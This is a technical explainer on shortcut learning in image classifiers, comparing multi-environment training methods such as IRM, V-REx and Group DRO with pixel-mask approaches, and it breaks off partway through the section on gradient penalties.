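# Removing Shortcuts with Several Training Environments: What the Methods Assume and When the Assumption Holds

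## Why a single training set can hide a shortcut

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model bases its predictions on something that merely accompanies the right answer in its training data. In the standard example, most photographs of cows show grass, so an image classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples to label new pictures) can score well by detecting grass, but then fails on a cow standing on a beach. A single training set, however large, often does not determine which feature a model should use. Researchers have developed two broad families of remedy for this problem. One uses training data from several distinct sources and keeps only the features that predict the label in the same way in all of them. The other uses annotations that mark which pixels in each image bear on the label.

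Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave a commercial image tagger a photograph of a cow in an alpine pasture, and it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow by the sea, its five most confident labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but no animal. They then compared error rates at familiar and new locations using images from camera traps, which are automatic cameras fixed at one spot, so the background hardly changes from picture to picture. A network trained on images from ten locations in the American Southwest misidentified the animal in 19.06% of test images from those locations, and in 41.04% of images from nine other locations in the same region with the same species.

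*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the failure with a thought experiment about cows and camels. Most of the cows in the training photographs stand in green pastures, and most of the camels stand in deserts. A network can then minimize its training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. The landscape is a shortcut, or spurious feature, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The animal's shape is the core feature, the one the model is meant to use. Which feature is core depends on what people want from the model, so the roles would be reversed for someone mapping deserts.

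The usual way to train a classifier does nothing to stop it from using a shortcut. Pooled training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), merges all the examples and looks for the model *f* that minimizes the average loss, (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ), where ℓ measures the error on image *x*ᵢ with label *y*ᵢ. The sum has no term for where an image came from or which part of it the model used.

The usual test does not reveal the shortcut either. Developers commonly split their data at random into a training part and a test part, so the shortcut works equally well in both. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: shape, location, and the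 number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). The network learned location. It did very well on new pictures with the old arrangement but fell to chance when the positions changed. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, added a circle, square or triangle to photographs of three dog breeds, one shape for each breed. An ordinary classifier got 192 of 201 test photographs right with the matching shapes in place, 89 with no shapes, and 10 when each shape pointed to the wrong breed. A random split would have produced only the first of these results. For use in the world, the important measure is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, which is accuracy on data from a distribution not seen in training.

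### Two explanations of the same counts

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of the difficulty, with a binary label, two binary features and two sources of data. Adapted to cows and camels, the example is an archive of 10,000 photographs, 5,000 from each of two countries. Each photograph has a code, 0 or 1, but the key to the codes is missing. The codes may record the animal (0 for cow, 1 for camel), with errors in 25% of cases, or the terrain (0 for pasture, 1 for desert), with errors in 15%. In the table, a feature "fits" when it agrees with the code.

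| | Whole archive | If codes record the animal: country 1 | If codes record the animal: country 2 | If codes record the terrain: country 1 | If codes record the terrain: country 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and terrain both fit | 6,375 | 3,000 | 3,375 | 3,400 | 2,975 |
| Only the animal fits | 1,125 | 750 | 375 | 600 | 525 |
| Only the terrain fits | 2,125 | 1,000 | 1,125 | 850 | 1,275 |
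| Neither fits | 375 | 250 | 125 | 150 | 225 |
| Share where the animal fits | 75% | 75% | 75% | 80% | 70% |
| Share where the terrain fits | 85% | 80% | 90% | 85% | 85% |

Both histories produce the same archive, and pooled training uses only the whole-archive column. Where animal and terrain disagree, the code matches the terrain 2,125 times and the animal 1,125 times, so the rule with the fewest errors follows the terrain and is right 85% of the time. That rule is the intended one if the codes record terrain, but a shortcut if they record the animal. In the second case, it will fail on most photographs from a third country where cows mostly stand on sand. Even ten million photographs in the same proportions would not show whether the codes record terrain or the animal.

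Lin and colleagues built two datasets from images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The core feature was the digit's shape in one dataset and its colour in the other. In the test images, the other feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Training on the pooled sources gave almost the same training accuracy on both datasets, 86.4% and 86.3%, but test accuracy was 14.5% where shape was the core feature and 80.1% where colour was. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which searches for one predictor that is optimal in every source, was also given the source of each image. Its test accuracy was 66.4% where shape was the core feature and 84.7% where colour was.

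The example illustrates a general problem. The same paper proves that for a pooled distribution of inputs and labels, a different process can generate the identical distribution but have different invariant features, some of them spurious under the original process. A learning algorithm can still learn the core feature, because every algorithm is biased toward some rules over others. As Geirhos and colleagues note, a convolutional network could not have used location to separate the stars from the moons, because it applies the same operations at every position in an image. But that bias comes from the designer, and it helps only when the designer has guessed correctly what the shortcut will be.

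Telling whether the codes record the animal or the terrain therefore requires information from outside the pooled data. One option is a record of where each example came from. The last two rows of the table show the archive separated by country. If the codes record the animal, the animal fits them 75% of the time in both countries, while the terrain fits 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. If they record the terrain, the terrain fits 85% of the time in both, and the animal's fit differs. Another option is a mask, a pixel-by-pixel annotation of each image that marks the parts relevant to the label. Outlining every cow and camel resolves the ambiguity without a second country, provided that the person drawing the outlines knows that the codes concern animals. Bassi and colleagues use such masks to mark the lungs in chest X-rays, and penalize the classifier during training for relying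 on anything outside the lungs.

### What counts as an environment

A source of data such as one of the two countries is called an environment. Each environment *e* has its own joint distribution *P*ₑ(*X*, *Y*) of inputs *X* and labels *Y*, and all the environments share the same task. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, used the term for experimental settings that share a target variable but differ in the distribution of the data, and the literature on deep networks adopted the idea. Environments can come from different places, times or measuring instruments. For text, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, give the example of formal book reviews and informal tweets. The environment label records which environment an example came from.

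A feature is invariant if its relation to the label is the same in every environment under consideration. In symbols, for a feature Φ(*X*) computed from the input, *P*ₑ(*Y* | Φ(*X*)) does not depend on the environment *e*. Lin and colleagues note that the literature has no single definition, and they reserve the term for the direct causes of the label. An algorithm can check only the first, weaker definition against data, since it is limited to the environments at hand.

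The joint distribution can change from one environment to another while the relationship between the shortcut and the label stays the same. Suppose a second photographer visits the same pastures and deserts with a darker lens. The new photos meet the definition of a new environment because their pixels have a different distribution, but grass goes with cows exactly as before. To expose the terrain as a shortcut, the environments must differ in *P*ₑ(*Y* | terrain). In the cows-and-camels example of Arjovsky and colleagues, the difference is modest, with 80% of the cows standing in green pastures in one environment and 90% in the other.

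People sometimes mistake other ways of dividing or enlarging a dataset for environments, the simplest being a random split. Two random halves of the archive follow the same distribution. The terrain matches about 85% of the codes in each half and the animal about 75%, so comparing the halves adds no information. Peters and colleagues describe the extreme case where all environments are identical and the variables are jointly Gaussian, so every subset of the features passes the test for invariance. Their method reports only the features common to all the subsets that pass, so here it reports none. A classifier can't select no features, because it must use something to predict.

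Splitting on some other variable can produce real differences, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that an arbitrary choice may destroy the invariance one is looking for. Suppose the codes do record the animal, and someone sorts the photographs into those where the animal matches the code and those where it does not. The animal now always matches the code in one group and never in the other. It therefore looks like the least stable feature in the archive, although the sorting created the instability.

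A group label states both the class of an example and the value of a known shortcut, such as "cow on sand", so it carries more information than an environment label. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports that its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. With pooled training, Sagawa and colleagues obtained 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst of the four groups. Group labels made that failure visible, and a training method can use them to minimize the loss on the worst group directly. But whoever writes group labels must already suspect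 the background, which isn't necessary for writing an environment label such as "taken in country 2". Grunenwald and colleagues note that IRM does not require anyone to annotate the shortcut, but does require a partition in which the strength of the shortcut varies.

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as mirror images, and keeps the original labels. A mirrored cow still stands on grass, so the relation between terrain and label is unchanged. Augmentation can break that relation by changing the terrain, but then the person who wrote the procedure has already decided that the model should ignore terrain. In the dialogue that closes their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues contrast augmentation, which enforces invariances that people already know, with IRM, which they intend for discovering unknown ones.

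### What shuffling discards

Standard practice discourages collecting environment labels. Much of machine learning assumes that training and test data come independently from one distribution, and developers make this roughly true by shuffling all the data before splitting it. Arjovsky and colleagues object that shuffling is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us". Data come from particular places and times, and how correlations change between them is evidence about which correlations are stable. In the archive of cows and camels, shuffling amounts to adding the two countries' columns together, and the separate columns cannot be recovered without a record of which country each example came from.

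Their example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits long used as a benchmark. Yadav and Bottou (2019) recount in *Cold Case* that NIST, the US standards agency, had first released a training set written by 2,000 Census Bureau employees and a considerably harder test set written by 500 high school students. The makers of MNIST wanted training and test sets with similar distributions, so they mixed the two populations. Wagstaff (2025) reports in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* that each group supplied 30,000 of the training images and 5,000 of the public test images. The groups differed in age and occupation, and NIST had also used different methods to cut the digits out of their forms. MNIST does not include the record of who wrote which digit.

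MNIST mixed clerks' and students' digits for a good reason. If every training digit comes from a clerk and every test digit from a student, a poor score is little help in judging which classifier is better at reading digits from a known population. But the mixing left no documented record of which group wrote each digit, so nobody could use MNIST to test which features of a handwritten 7 hold for both groups. Yadav and Bottou recovered the record through a long reconstruction, matching each MNIST image to its NIST original by details as fine as the smoothing at the edges of the strokes. They found that the two groups alternated through most of the training file, with the students' digits at the even-numbered positions. The order of the images had therefore encoded the environment labels, but this was undocumented, and any user who shuffled the file erased them. The example shows how such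 a record gets lost, not that MNIST contains a shortcut tied to the writers.

### Invariant in every environment and still a shortcut

A shortcut can stay hidden even with a complete set of environment labels. Suppose the codes record the animal, but the terrain fits 85% of them in both countries, instead of 80% in one and 90% in the other. Animal and terrain are now both invariant features. A method that discards only what varies will keep the terrain, which is still the better predictor, and will fail on the beach just as pooled training does. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) calls such features "spurious invariant features" and uses the background behind cows and camels as its example.

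More data of the same kind does not help either. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* for a linear model with Gaussian noise in which the label generates the shortcut. If the shortcut depends on the label in the same way in every training environment, no sample size is enough to identify the truly stable features. The proof covers only that model, but the reason is the same as in the table of counts. If two explanations imply the same distribution in every environment, data from those environments cannot distinguish them.

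Which features count as invariant therefore depends partly on the set of environments. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) measures how heterogeneous a set is by how few features remain invariant across it. Terrain would stop being invariant if we added a third country where the cows graze on sand, but not if the third country had the same pastures as the first two.

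## The case for training on several environments

The strength of a shortcut usually depends on how the data was collected. The share of cows photographed on grass varies with where the photographers go, but the shape of a cow does not. Advocates of training on several environments therefore distrust correlations that change with the source of the data. With environment labels, researchers can measure this change without first suspecting that grass is a shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues see the same reasoning in physics. If the same equations describe a falling apple and the motion of the planets, they will probably hold well beyond the cases already observed.

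### Invariant causal prediction

The statistical version of this idea predates its use in deep networks. Invariant causal prediction (ICP), the method of Peters and colleagues, looks for the causes of a target variable *Y* among measured variables *X*₁, …, *X*ₚ. It rests on a property of direct causes. Given the values of all of them, the distribution of *Y* stays the same however the other variables change, so long as nothing interferes with *Y* itself. In the linear case, one equation then holds in every environment *e*:

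*Y*ₑ = μ + *X*ₑγ + εₑ

The coefficients γ are nonzero only for the direct causes. The noise εₑ is independent of those causes and has the same distribution in every environment, while the distribution of *X*ₑ may vary freely.

ICP tests, for each subset of the variables, whether such an equation could hold with the same coefficients and noise distribution in every environment. Several subsets may pass, and ICP reports only the variables that appear in all of them. The true set of causes passes with high probability, so the reported list rarely includes a false cause, though it may omit some true ones. The analyst doesn't need to know what changed between the environments or which variables the change affected.

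Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varies more when experimenters have disabled other genes than in ordinary observations, so the empty set of predictors fails the test. The difference between the two settings is no longer significant given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, so the second gene passes as a predictor of the first.

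ICP does not work for photographs. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that it assumes a meaningful causal graph among the observed variables, which makes little sense for pixels, and that its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Twenty variables have more than a million subsets to test, and a small photograph has thousands of pixels.

### A cause, an effect and two noise levels

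Arjovsky and colleagues use a three-variable example to show what a method for deep networks would have to achieve. *X*₁ is a cause of *Y*, and *X*₂ is an effect of it:

*X*₁ = noise with variance σ²
*Y* = *X*₁ + noise with variance σ²
*X*₂ = *Y* + noise with variance 1

The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The best linear predictor of *Y* has a coefficient of 1 if it uses only *X*₁, whatever σ² is, and σ²/(σ² + ½) if it uses only *X*₂. If it uses both, the coefficients are 1/(σ² + 1) on *X*₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on *X*₂. The table gives these values and the mean squared error of each rule in the environment for which it is optimal.

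| Predictors | Coefficients, σ² = 10 | Coefficients, σ² = 20 | Error, σ² = 10 | Error, σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *X*₁ only | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| *X*₂ only | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| *X*₁ and *X*₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Only the first row, the rule based on the cause, has the same coefficient in both environments. It also has by far the largest errors, so pooled training puts a weight of about 0.94 on the effect and 0.06 on the cause. The pooled rule works well until something disturbs *X*₂. In an environment that sets *X*₂ to a million, its predictions are off by more than 900,000, while the rule based on the cause is no worse than before.

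The changes in the other coefficients are small (0.909 to 0.952, for example) but measurable with enough data. ICP also fails on this example. The noise in *Y* has a different variance in the two environments, so even the correct rule leaves errors with different distributions, and the test would reject it. IRM therefore requires only that the same predictor be optimal in every environment, and allows the errors to differ.

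### From the principle to IRMv1

IRM treats a model as two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier *w* turns the features into a prediction. Write *R*ₑ for the risk in environment *e*, meaning the average loss there. IRM looks for the representation and classifier that solve a problem with two levels:

minimize Σₑ *R*ₑ(*w* ∘ Φ) over Φ and *w*,
subject to: in every training environment *e*, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than *w*.

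With squared error or cross-entropy loss, the expected label given the features determines the best classifier. The constraint then requires E[*Y* | Φ(*X*)] to be equal across environments wherever their features overlap. A representation that discards all information about *X* also satisfies the constraint, so the objective includes the sum of risks to rule this out.

The problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains its own optimization problem. Checking a single candidate for Φ means training the best classifier for every environment, and each small change to Φ means training them all again. Arjovsky and colleagues reach a practical version in several steps.

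*Invariant Risk Minimization* first replaces the constraint with a penalty, so the objective becomes the sum of risks plus λ times a measure of how far *w* is from optimal in each environment. A natural measure is the distance between *w* and the best classifier for that environment, but it fails even in the example above. Suppose Φ leaves *X*₁ alone and multiplies *X*₂ by a number *c*, while *w* uses only the first feature. At *c* = 0, *X*₂ is gone and *w* is optimal. At *c* = 0.01, *X*₂ is almost gone, but the best classifier for the environment with σ² = 10 can undo the shrinking by giving the second feature a weight of about 91. The penalty grows without limit as *c* approaches 0 and drops to zero only at *c* = 0 itself, so its slope leads gradient descent away from the solution. For linear regression, the paper instead measures how much *w* violates the equations that the best classifier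 must satisfy. That quantity changes smoothly with *c* and has its minimum at *c* = 0.

A loophole remains. Shrinking the features and enlarging the classifier by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged but pushes the penalty toward zero. Arjovsky and colleagues close it by fixing the classifier in advance and training only Φ. They prove that for linear predictors a single fixed number, *w* = 1.0, is sufficient. Φ now outputs the prediction itself, and *w* is a "dummy" that multiplies it by one. The result is IRMv1:

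minimize Σₑ [ *R*ₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇*R*ₑ(*w*·Φ)‖² ] over Φ, with the gradient taken with respect to *w* at *w* = 1.0.

The dummy classifier scales the model's output. If scaling it slightly up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the gradient there is not zero and IRMv1 penalizes the model. A model that relies on a shortcut tends to be overconfident where the shortcut is weak and underconfident where it is strong, so no single scale suits both environments. When the penalty weight λ is 0, IRMv1 is the same as pooled training.

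### Equal risks and worst-case risks

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a simpler signal. Their method, V-REx, adds the variance of the risks to their sum:

minimize Σₑ *R*ₑ(θ) + β · Var(*R*₁(θ), …, *R*ₘ(θ))

If a model does better in one training environment than another, the reason may be a shortcut that is stronger there. V-REx pushes the model toward equal risk (average loss) across environments, even if this raises the risk in the easier one. The reasoning is that differences between the training environments may grow at test time, and a model with equal risks should then get worse by less.

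Equal risks are the wrong target when one environment is harder for reasons unrelated to any shortcut. In the example of the cause and the effect, V-REx penalizes the correct rule for the gap between its errors of 10 and 20, but barely penalizes the pooled rule, whose errors are about 0.92 and 0.96. Krueger and colleagues found that V-REx performs poorly on problems of this kind, where the noise in the label varies by environment, and that IRM does better on them. V-REx did better than IRM when the mix of inputs also varied, for instance when some digits were more common in one environment.

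Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, minimizes the largest risk instead of the sum:

minimize max over groups *g* of *R*_g(θ)

Group DRO needs a group label, such as "waterbird on land", for every training example, although the model does not see the label at test time. At first the method hardly worked, because a large network can fit its training set perfectly, including the rarest group, and the largest training risk then falls to zero, leaving nothing to minimize. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognize blond hair and the shortcut was gender, pooled training and Group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

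The remedy was to stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalizing large weights much more strongly or by stopping training early. With early stopping, Group DRO reached worst-group accuracies of 86.0% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on the celebrity photographs and 77.7% on a language task, compared with 60.0%, 41.1% and 66.0% for the best pooled runs. Its average accuracy was one to three points lower than that of pooled training stopped equally early.

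| Method | What it minimizes or tests | Label needed for each training example, besides the class |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | Average loss | None |
| ICP | Equality of coefficients and noise across environments | Environment |
| IRMv1 | Sum of risks, plus the squared gradient in each environment | Environment |
| V-REx | Sum of risks, plus their variance | Environment |
| Group DRO | Largest risk of any group | Group (class and shortcut value) |

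Group DRO can also use environments in place of groups, but it then no longer protects against shortcuts. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, minimizing the worst risk over environments gives the same solution as minimizing some weighted average of their risks. In their two-environment example, reweighting the environments still leaves a large coefficient on the variable that the target causes.

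### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of these methods is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from the handwritten digits of MNIST. They made each image in four steps:

1. Give the image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to obtain the final label.
3. Copy the final label to a colour code, and flip the code with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
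4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The shape of the digit therefore agrees with the final label 75% of the time in all three environments. Colour agrees with the label 80%, 90% and 10% of the time, respectively. The cow and camel archive has the same proportions, with the animal in place of shape and the terrain in place of colour.

The label noise is essential to the design because shape would otherwise predict the label perfectly, and using colour would not improve accuracy on the pooled training data. The noise limits any model that uses only shape to 75% accuracy on average, even if it recognises every digit correctly. A model that follows colour gets 85% on the pooled training data but 10% in the test environment.

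The penalty in IRMv1 separates shape from colour. With label, shape and colour coded as +1 or −1 and squared error as the loss, a model that uses only colour outputs *a* for one colour and −*a* for the other. The best value of *a* is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the first environment and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the second. At *a* = 0.7, *a* is too large for the first environment and too small for the second, so both gradients are nonzero and the model is penalised. For a model that uses only shape, the best value is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 in both environments, so the penalty at *a* = 0.5 is zero.

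Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks ten times with each method and reported these averages:

| Training method | Accuracy in the training environments | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible with shape alone | 75% | 75% |

IRM recovered almost nine-tenths of the gap between pooled training on coloured images and pooled training on grey ones, without any information identifying colour as the shortcut. Using the same settings, Krueger and colleagues obtained 68.7% accuracy in the test environment with V-REx, but only 22.3% with Group DRO when they used the environments as its groups. Group DRO did poorly because a rule based on colour is wrong at most 20% of the time in either training environment, while a rule based on shape is wrong 25% of the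 time, so the colour rule has the lower worst-case error. With groups defined by colour and label instead, the shape rule would have the lower worst-case error, because the colour rule is always wrong in a group where colour and label disagree.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) notes that the published IRM network was the best of many with random settings, chosen by its accuracy in the test environment. The pooled networks were not selected this way. In real use, a developer has no data from the test environment. Validation data from the training environments are a poor substitute, because relying on colour raises accuracy on them just as it does on the training data. When Krueger and colleagues selected settings on such validation data, using the version of Colored MNIST in the DomainBed test suite, the differences disappeared,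 with accuracies of 52.0% for pooled training, 51.8% for IRM and 52.1% for V-REx. Colored MNIST shows that environment labels contain the information needed to reject colour, but not that a developer could have found the right value of λ without already knowing how the colours would change.

A single test environment can also mislead. A model that had learned the colour rule in reverse would score 90% in this one, well above the highest score possible from shape alone. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* warns that badly chosen test environments make models seem invariant when they are not, and recommends evaluating each model on a varied set of them.

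Arjovsky and colleagues advocate IRM but do not expect it to help everywhere. They suggest that when people label images by looking at them, the relation between image and label may be stable across environments, so pooled training has a good chance of success. They see more need for invariance when the label comes from another source, for example when the input is an X-ray and the label is a biopsy result. Pooled training has proved hard to beat on real image collections, which partly supports their view.

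### Where the gradient penalty fails

Kamath and colleagues found a deeper difficulty than the practical one of choosing λ. They simplified Colored MNIST so that each input has two parts, shape and colour, both coded as +1 or −1. Shape disagrees with the label with probability α in every environment, and colour disagrees with probability β, which varies between environments. In the original design α is 0.25, and the practical form of IRM finds the right predictor. They then made shape more reliable by setting α = 0.1, and used training environments with β = 0.2 and β = 0.25.

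The table compares three predictors, along with one that always outputs zero. "Exact IRM" solves the two-level problem with unrestricted classifiers. "Scalar IRM" allows only classifiers that multiply by a number, and is what IRMv1 becomes as λ grows without limit. The loss is half the squared error.

| Predictor | Output when shape and colour are both +1 | Output when shape is +1 and colour is −1 | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 |
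|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Exact IRM ignores colour, but scalar IRM depends on it even more than pooled training does, and has a higher loss when the colours reverse. This happens because scalar IRM tests only the predictor's overall scale. At β = 0.2, the correct expectation is 0.95 when shape and colour agree and 0.38 when they conflict, while the scalar predictor outputs 0.96 and 0.29. It is slightly overconfident in the common case and clearly underconfident in the rare one. These two errors cancel in the gradient, as do the errors at every other value of β.

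More environments of the same kind do not solve the problem. Kamath and colleagues prove that in this setting any two different environments already provide all the information that more could. The false predictor passes the test in every environment, and it has a lower loss than the invariant one when every β is below 0.28. Scalar IRM therefore selects it even with unlimited training environments in that range. It selects the invariant predictor if the average β lies between about 0.29 and 0.71, where colour carries much less information.

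The failure requires α to be below about 0.146 (or above 0.854), so it arises when the core feature predicts the label well. The success on the original Colored MNIST therefore looks somewhat fortunate, since its 25% label noise is higher than one would hope to find in a real dataset. However, all three trained predictors in the table agree on the sign of the output. Scalar IRM gets the confidence wrong, but a classifier based on it would still be right 90% of the time at β = 0.9. The example shows that the gradient penalty does not guarantee invariance, though the harm in this case is limited.

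IRMv1 did less badly with real networks than the theory predicts. Kamath and colleagues trained networks on a matching version of Colored MNIST, and IRMv1 and pooled training had about the same test loss. IRMv1 fell further behind pooled training when they gave the network shape and colour separately, which is closer to the two-part example.

They identified two further weaknesses, the first of which concerns sampling. With a finite number of images, the measured correlations differ slightly from the true ones, so there may be no useful predictor that is exactly invariant. They simulated this by changing the probabilities in three environments by at most 0.005, for example from 0.25 and 0.1 to 0.245 and 0.105. Scalar IRM then returned the predictor that always outputs zero. IRMv1 with a moderate λ tolerated the change, which is another reason the value of λ matters.

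The second weakness affects even exact IRM, because a feature's relation to the label can be invariant while the loss from using it varies between environments. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments with two invariant features. The loss from using the first is 0.47 everywhere, while the loss from using the second is slightly lower in some environments and slightly higher in others. If the second gives the lower loss in every training environment, IRM selects it, although the first has the lower worst-case loss across the family.

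#### Later repairs

Some repairs follow directly from this analysis. Kamath and colleagues suggest allowing a richer class of classifiers than multiplication by a number, and requiring the shared classifier to be only nearly optimal in each environment, but they leave open the problem of finding a practical algorithm for the second. Another option is to combine penalties. In the two-part example, the invariant predictor has a loss of 0.18 in both training environments, while the scalar one has losses of 0.15 and 0.17, a difference that the variance term of V-REx would penalize. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) reviews variants of IRM such as Pareto IRM, which balances the losses of pooled training, IRMv1 and risk extrapolation.

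Yoshida and Slavakis address a different fault, related to the early trouble with Group DRO. They prove that if the total training loss is small, the gradient penalty must be small too. If a network is large enough to fit its training images almost perfectly, the penalty is therefore close to zero, whichever features the network uses. Similar environments make this worse, because a shortcut can then keep the loss low in all of them.

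The proposed remedy squares the gradient for each example before averaging, so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel. It then penalizes either the variance of this average across environments or an extrapolated worst case. With a ResNet-18, a standard image network, the variance version raised test accuracy on Colored MNIST from 64.7% to 68.1% for IRMv1, and from 66.5% to 69.0% for a Bayesian variant. In a linear problem with two environments, the extrapolated version cut the error in the causal coefficients from 0.80 to 0.22. When the environments were more alike, it cut the error only from 1.42 to 1.01, so a better penalty makes more use of the differences between environments but still depends on them.

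### Features that vary but are still useful

These critics all accept that a model should ignore features whose relation to the label varies. Zuo and Wang (2026) disagree in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, arguing that the data seldom include every cause of the outcome and that an unstable feature may be the best available stand-in for a missing cause. For example, a laboratory measurement can reflect a patient's underlying condition without causing the outcome a doctor wants to predict. The measurement is useful for prediction as long as hospitals don't change how they take it, which would shift its correlation with the outcome.

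Their main example has an outcome with two causes, *Y* = *C*₁ + *C*₂ + noise, of which only *C*₂ is observed. A third variable, *X* = *C*₁ − *C*₂ + noise, has no effect on *Y* but carries information about the missing cause. All the causes and noise terms have variance 1. Predicting from *C*₂ alone gives a mean squared error of 2, and using *X* as well reduces it to 1.5. Adding noise to *X* shrinks this advantage. For a rule fitted to undisturbed data, the advantage disappears when the added noise has variance 2, and with more noise the rule predicts worse than *C*₂ alone.

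A shift in the average of the hidden cause instead makes *X* more valuable. But it leaves an invariance method with no predictors it can use, because the expected value of *Y* changes between environments whether one conditions on *C*₂, on *X* or on both. Even *C*₂, the observed true cause, fails the test.

Zuo and Wang found such a collapse in data on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They treated each of 730 days as an environment and predicted a transformed count of rentals from four weather variables. ICP selected no variables, so it predicted the same value for every hour. Its mean squared error on held-out days was 47.44, compared with 35.08 for ordinary least squares on the pooled data. Weather affects cycling, but its measured relation to rentals varied too much over the two years to pass ICP's test.

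Environment-adaptive covariate selection (EACS) chooses which variables to use in each environment. It fits one predictor to the pooled data for each subset of variables, then learns from the training environments how the best subset depends on summaries of the inputs, such as their variances and correlations. In a new environment it needs a batch of inputs but no labels. If *X* has become much noisier, for instance, its variance will be higher. On the bicycle data, EACS had an error of 33.78, while a model that let every coefficient vary with the same summaries had an error of 30.37. On census data, where the task was to predict income in states left out of training, EACS improved only slightly on least squares (0.6140 against 0.6165), and the difference was small relative to the variation between groups of states.

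The disagreement is largely about which changes a predictor should be prepared for. A predictor based on all the true causes of *Y* is the best choice if the environment may change in any way that leaves the mechanism behind *Y* intact. If changes are likely to be moderate, a predictor that also uses unstable features can be more accurate. IRM's stated goal is to perform well in the worst case over all possible environments. The bicycle data show that preparing for the worst case can substantially reduce accuracy when changes are moderate, but they don't show that IRM fails at its stated goal. A developer who expects next year's conditions to resemble this year's may therefore be giving up accuracy to guard against changes that never happen.

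EACS still needs several environments. Zuo and Wang acknowledge that it can learn when to drop a feature only if the feature became unreliable in some of the training environments. Some changes are also impossible to detect without labels. Extra noise in the hidden cause makes *X* more useful and extra noise in *X* makes it less useful, but both have exactly the same effect on the observed inputs.

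## The case for marking the relevant pixels

People often know where in an image the evidence lies. A radiologist knows, without comparing X-rays from several hospitals, that tuberculosis shows in the lungs and not in a letter "R" printed beside the patient's neck. Advocates of masks want to give the training procedure this knowledge directly, instead of relying on differences between environments to reveal it. A mask can work even when every training image contains the shortcut and all the images come from one distribution.

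Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) built a dataset with this problem, Decoy MNIST, in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Each image shows a handwritten digit and a small grey square in a randomly chosen corner. In the training images the shade of the square is 255 − 25*y* for the digit *y*, so the square alone identifies the digit. In the test images the shade is random. A small network scored 99.6% on the training images but 55% on the test images, compared with 96% on the test images of ordinary MNIST. Training with masks that marked the squares as irrelevant restored test accuracy to the ordinary MNIST level. Dividing the training images into environments could not have helped, because the square predicts the digit perfectly in every subset.

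In a similar case from medicine, Bassi and colleagues trained a tuberculosis detector on X-rays of patients from one collection and healthy people from another, because the largest open collection of tuberculosis X-rays contains no healthy people. The environment label then coincides with the class. IRM requires a feature value that occurs in both sources to predict the same label in both, which is impossible here. The only features exempt from this requirement are those that never take the same value in both sources, such as a mark that identifies the hospital. A lung mask excludes that mark in images from either source.

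### Penalizing the gradient

Ross and colleagues reason from a conditional. If an explanation faithfully describes how a model behaves, then forcing the explanation to agree with expert knowledge should bring the behaviour into line as well. Their explanation is the input gradient, which measures how fast the model's output changes when a pixel changes slightly. It is a simple kind of attribution map, meaning a score for each pixel that estimates how much it influenced the output. The training loss has three terms:

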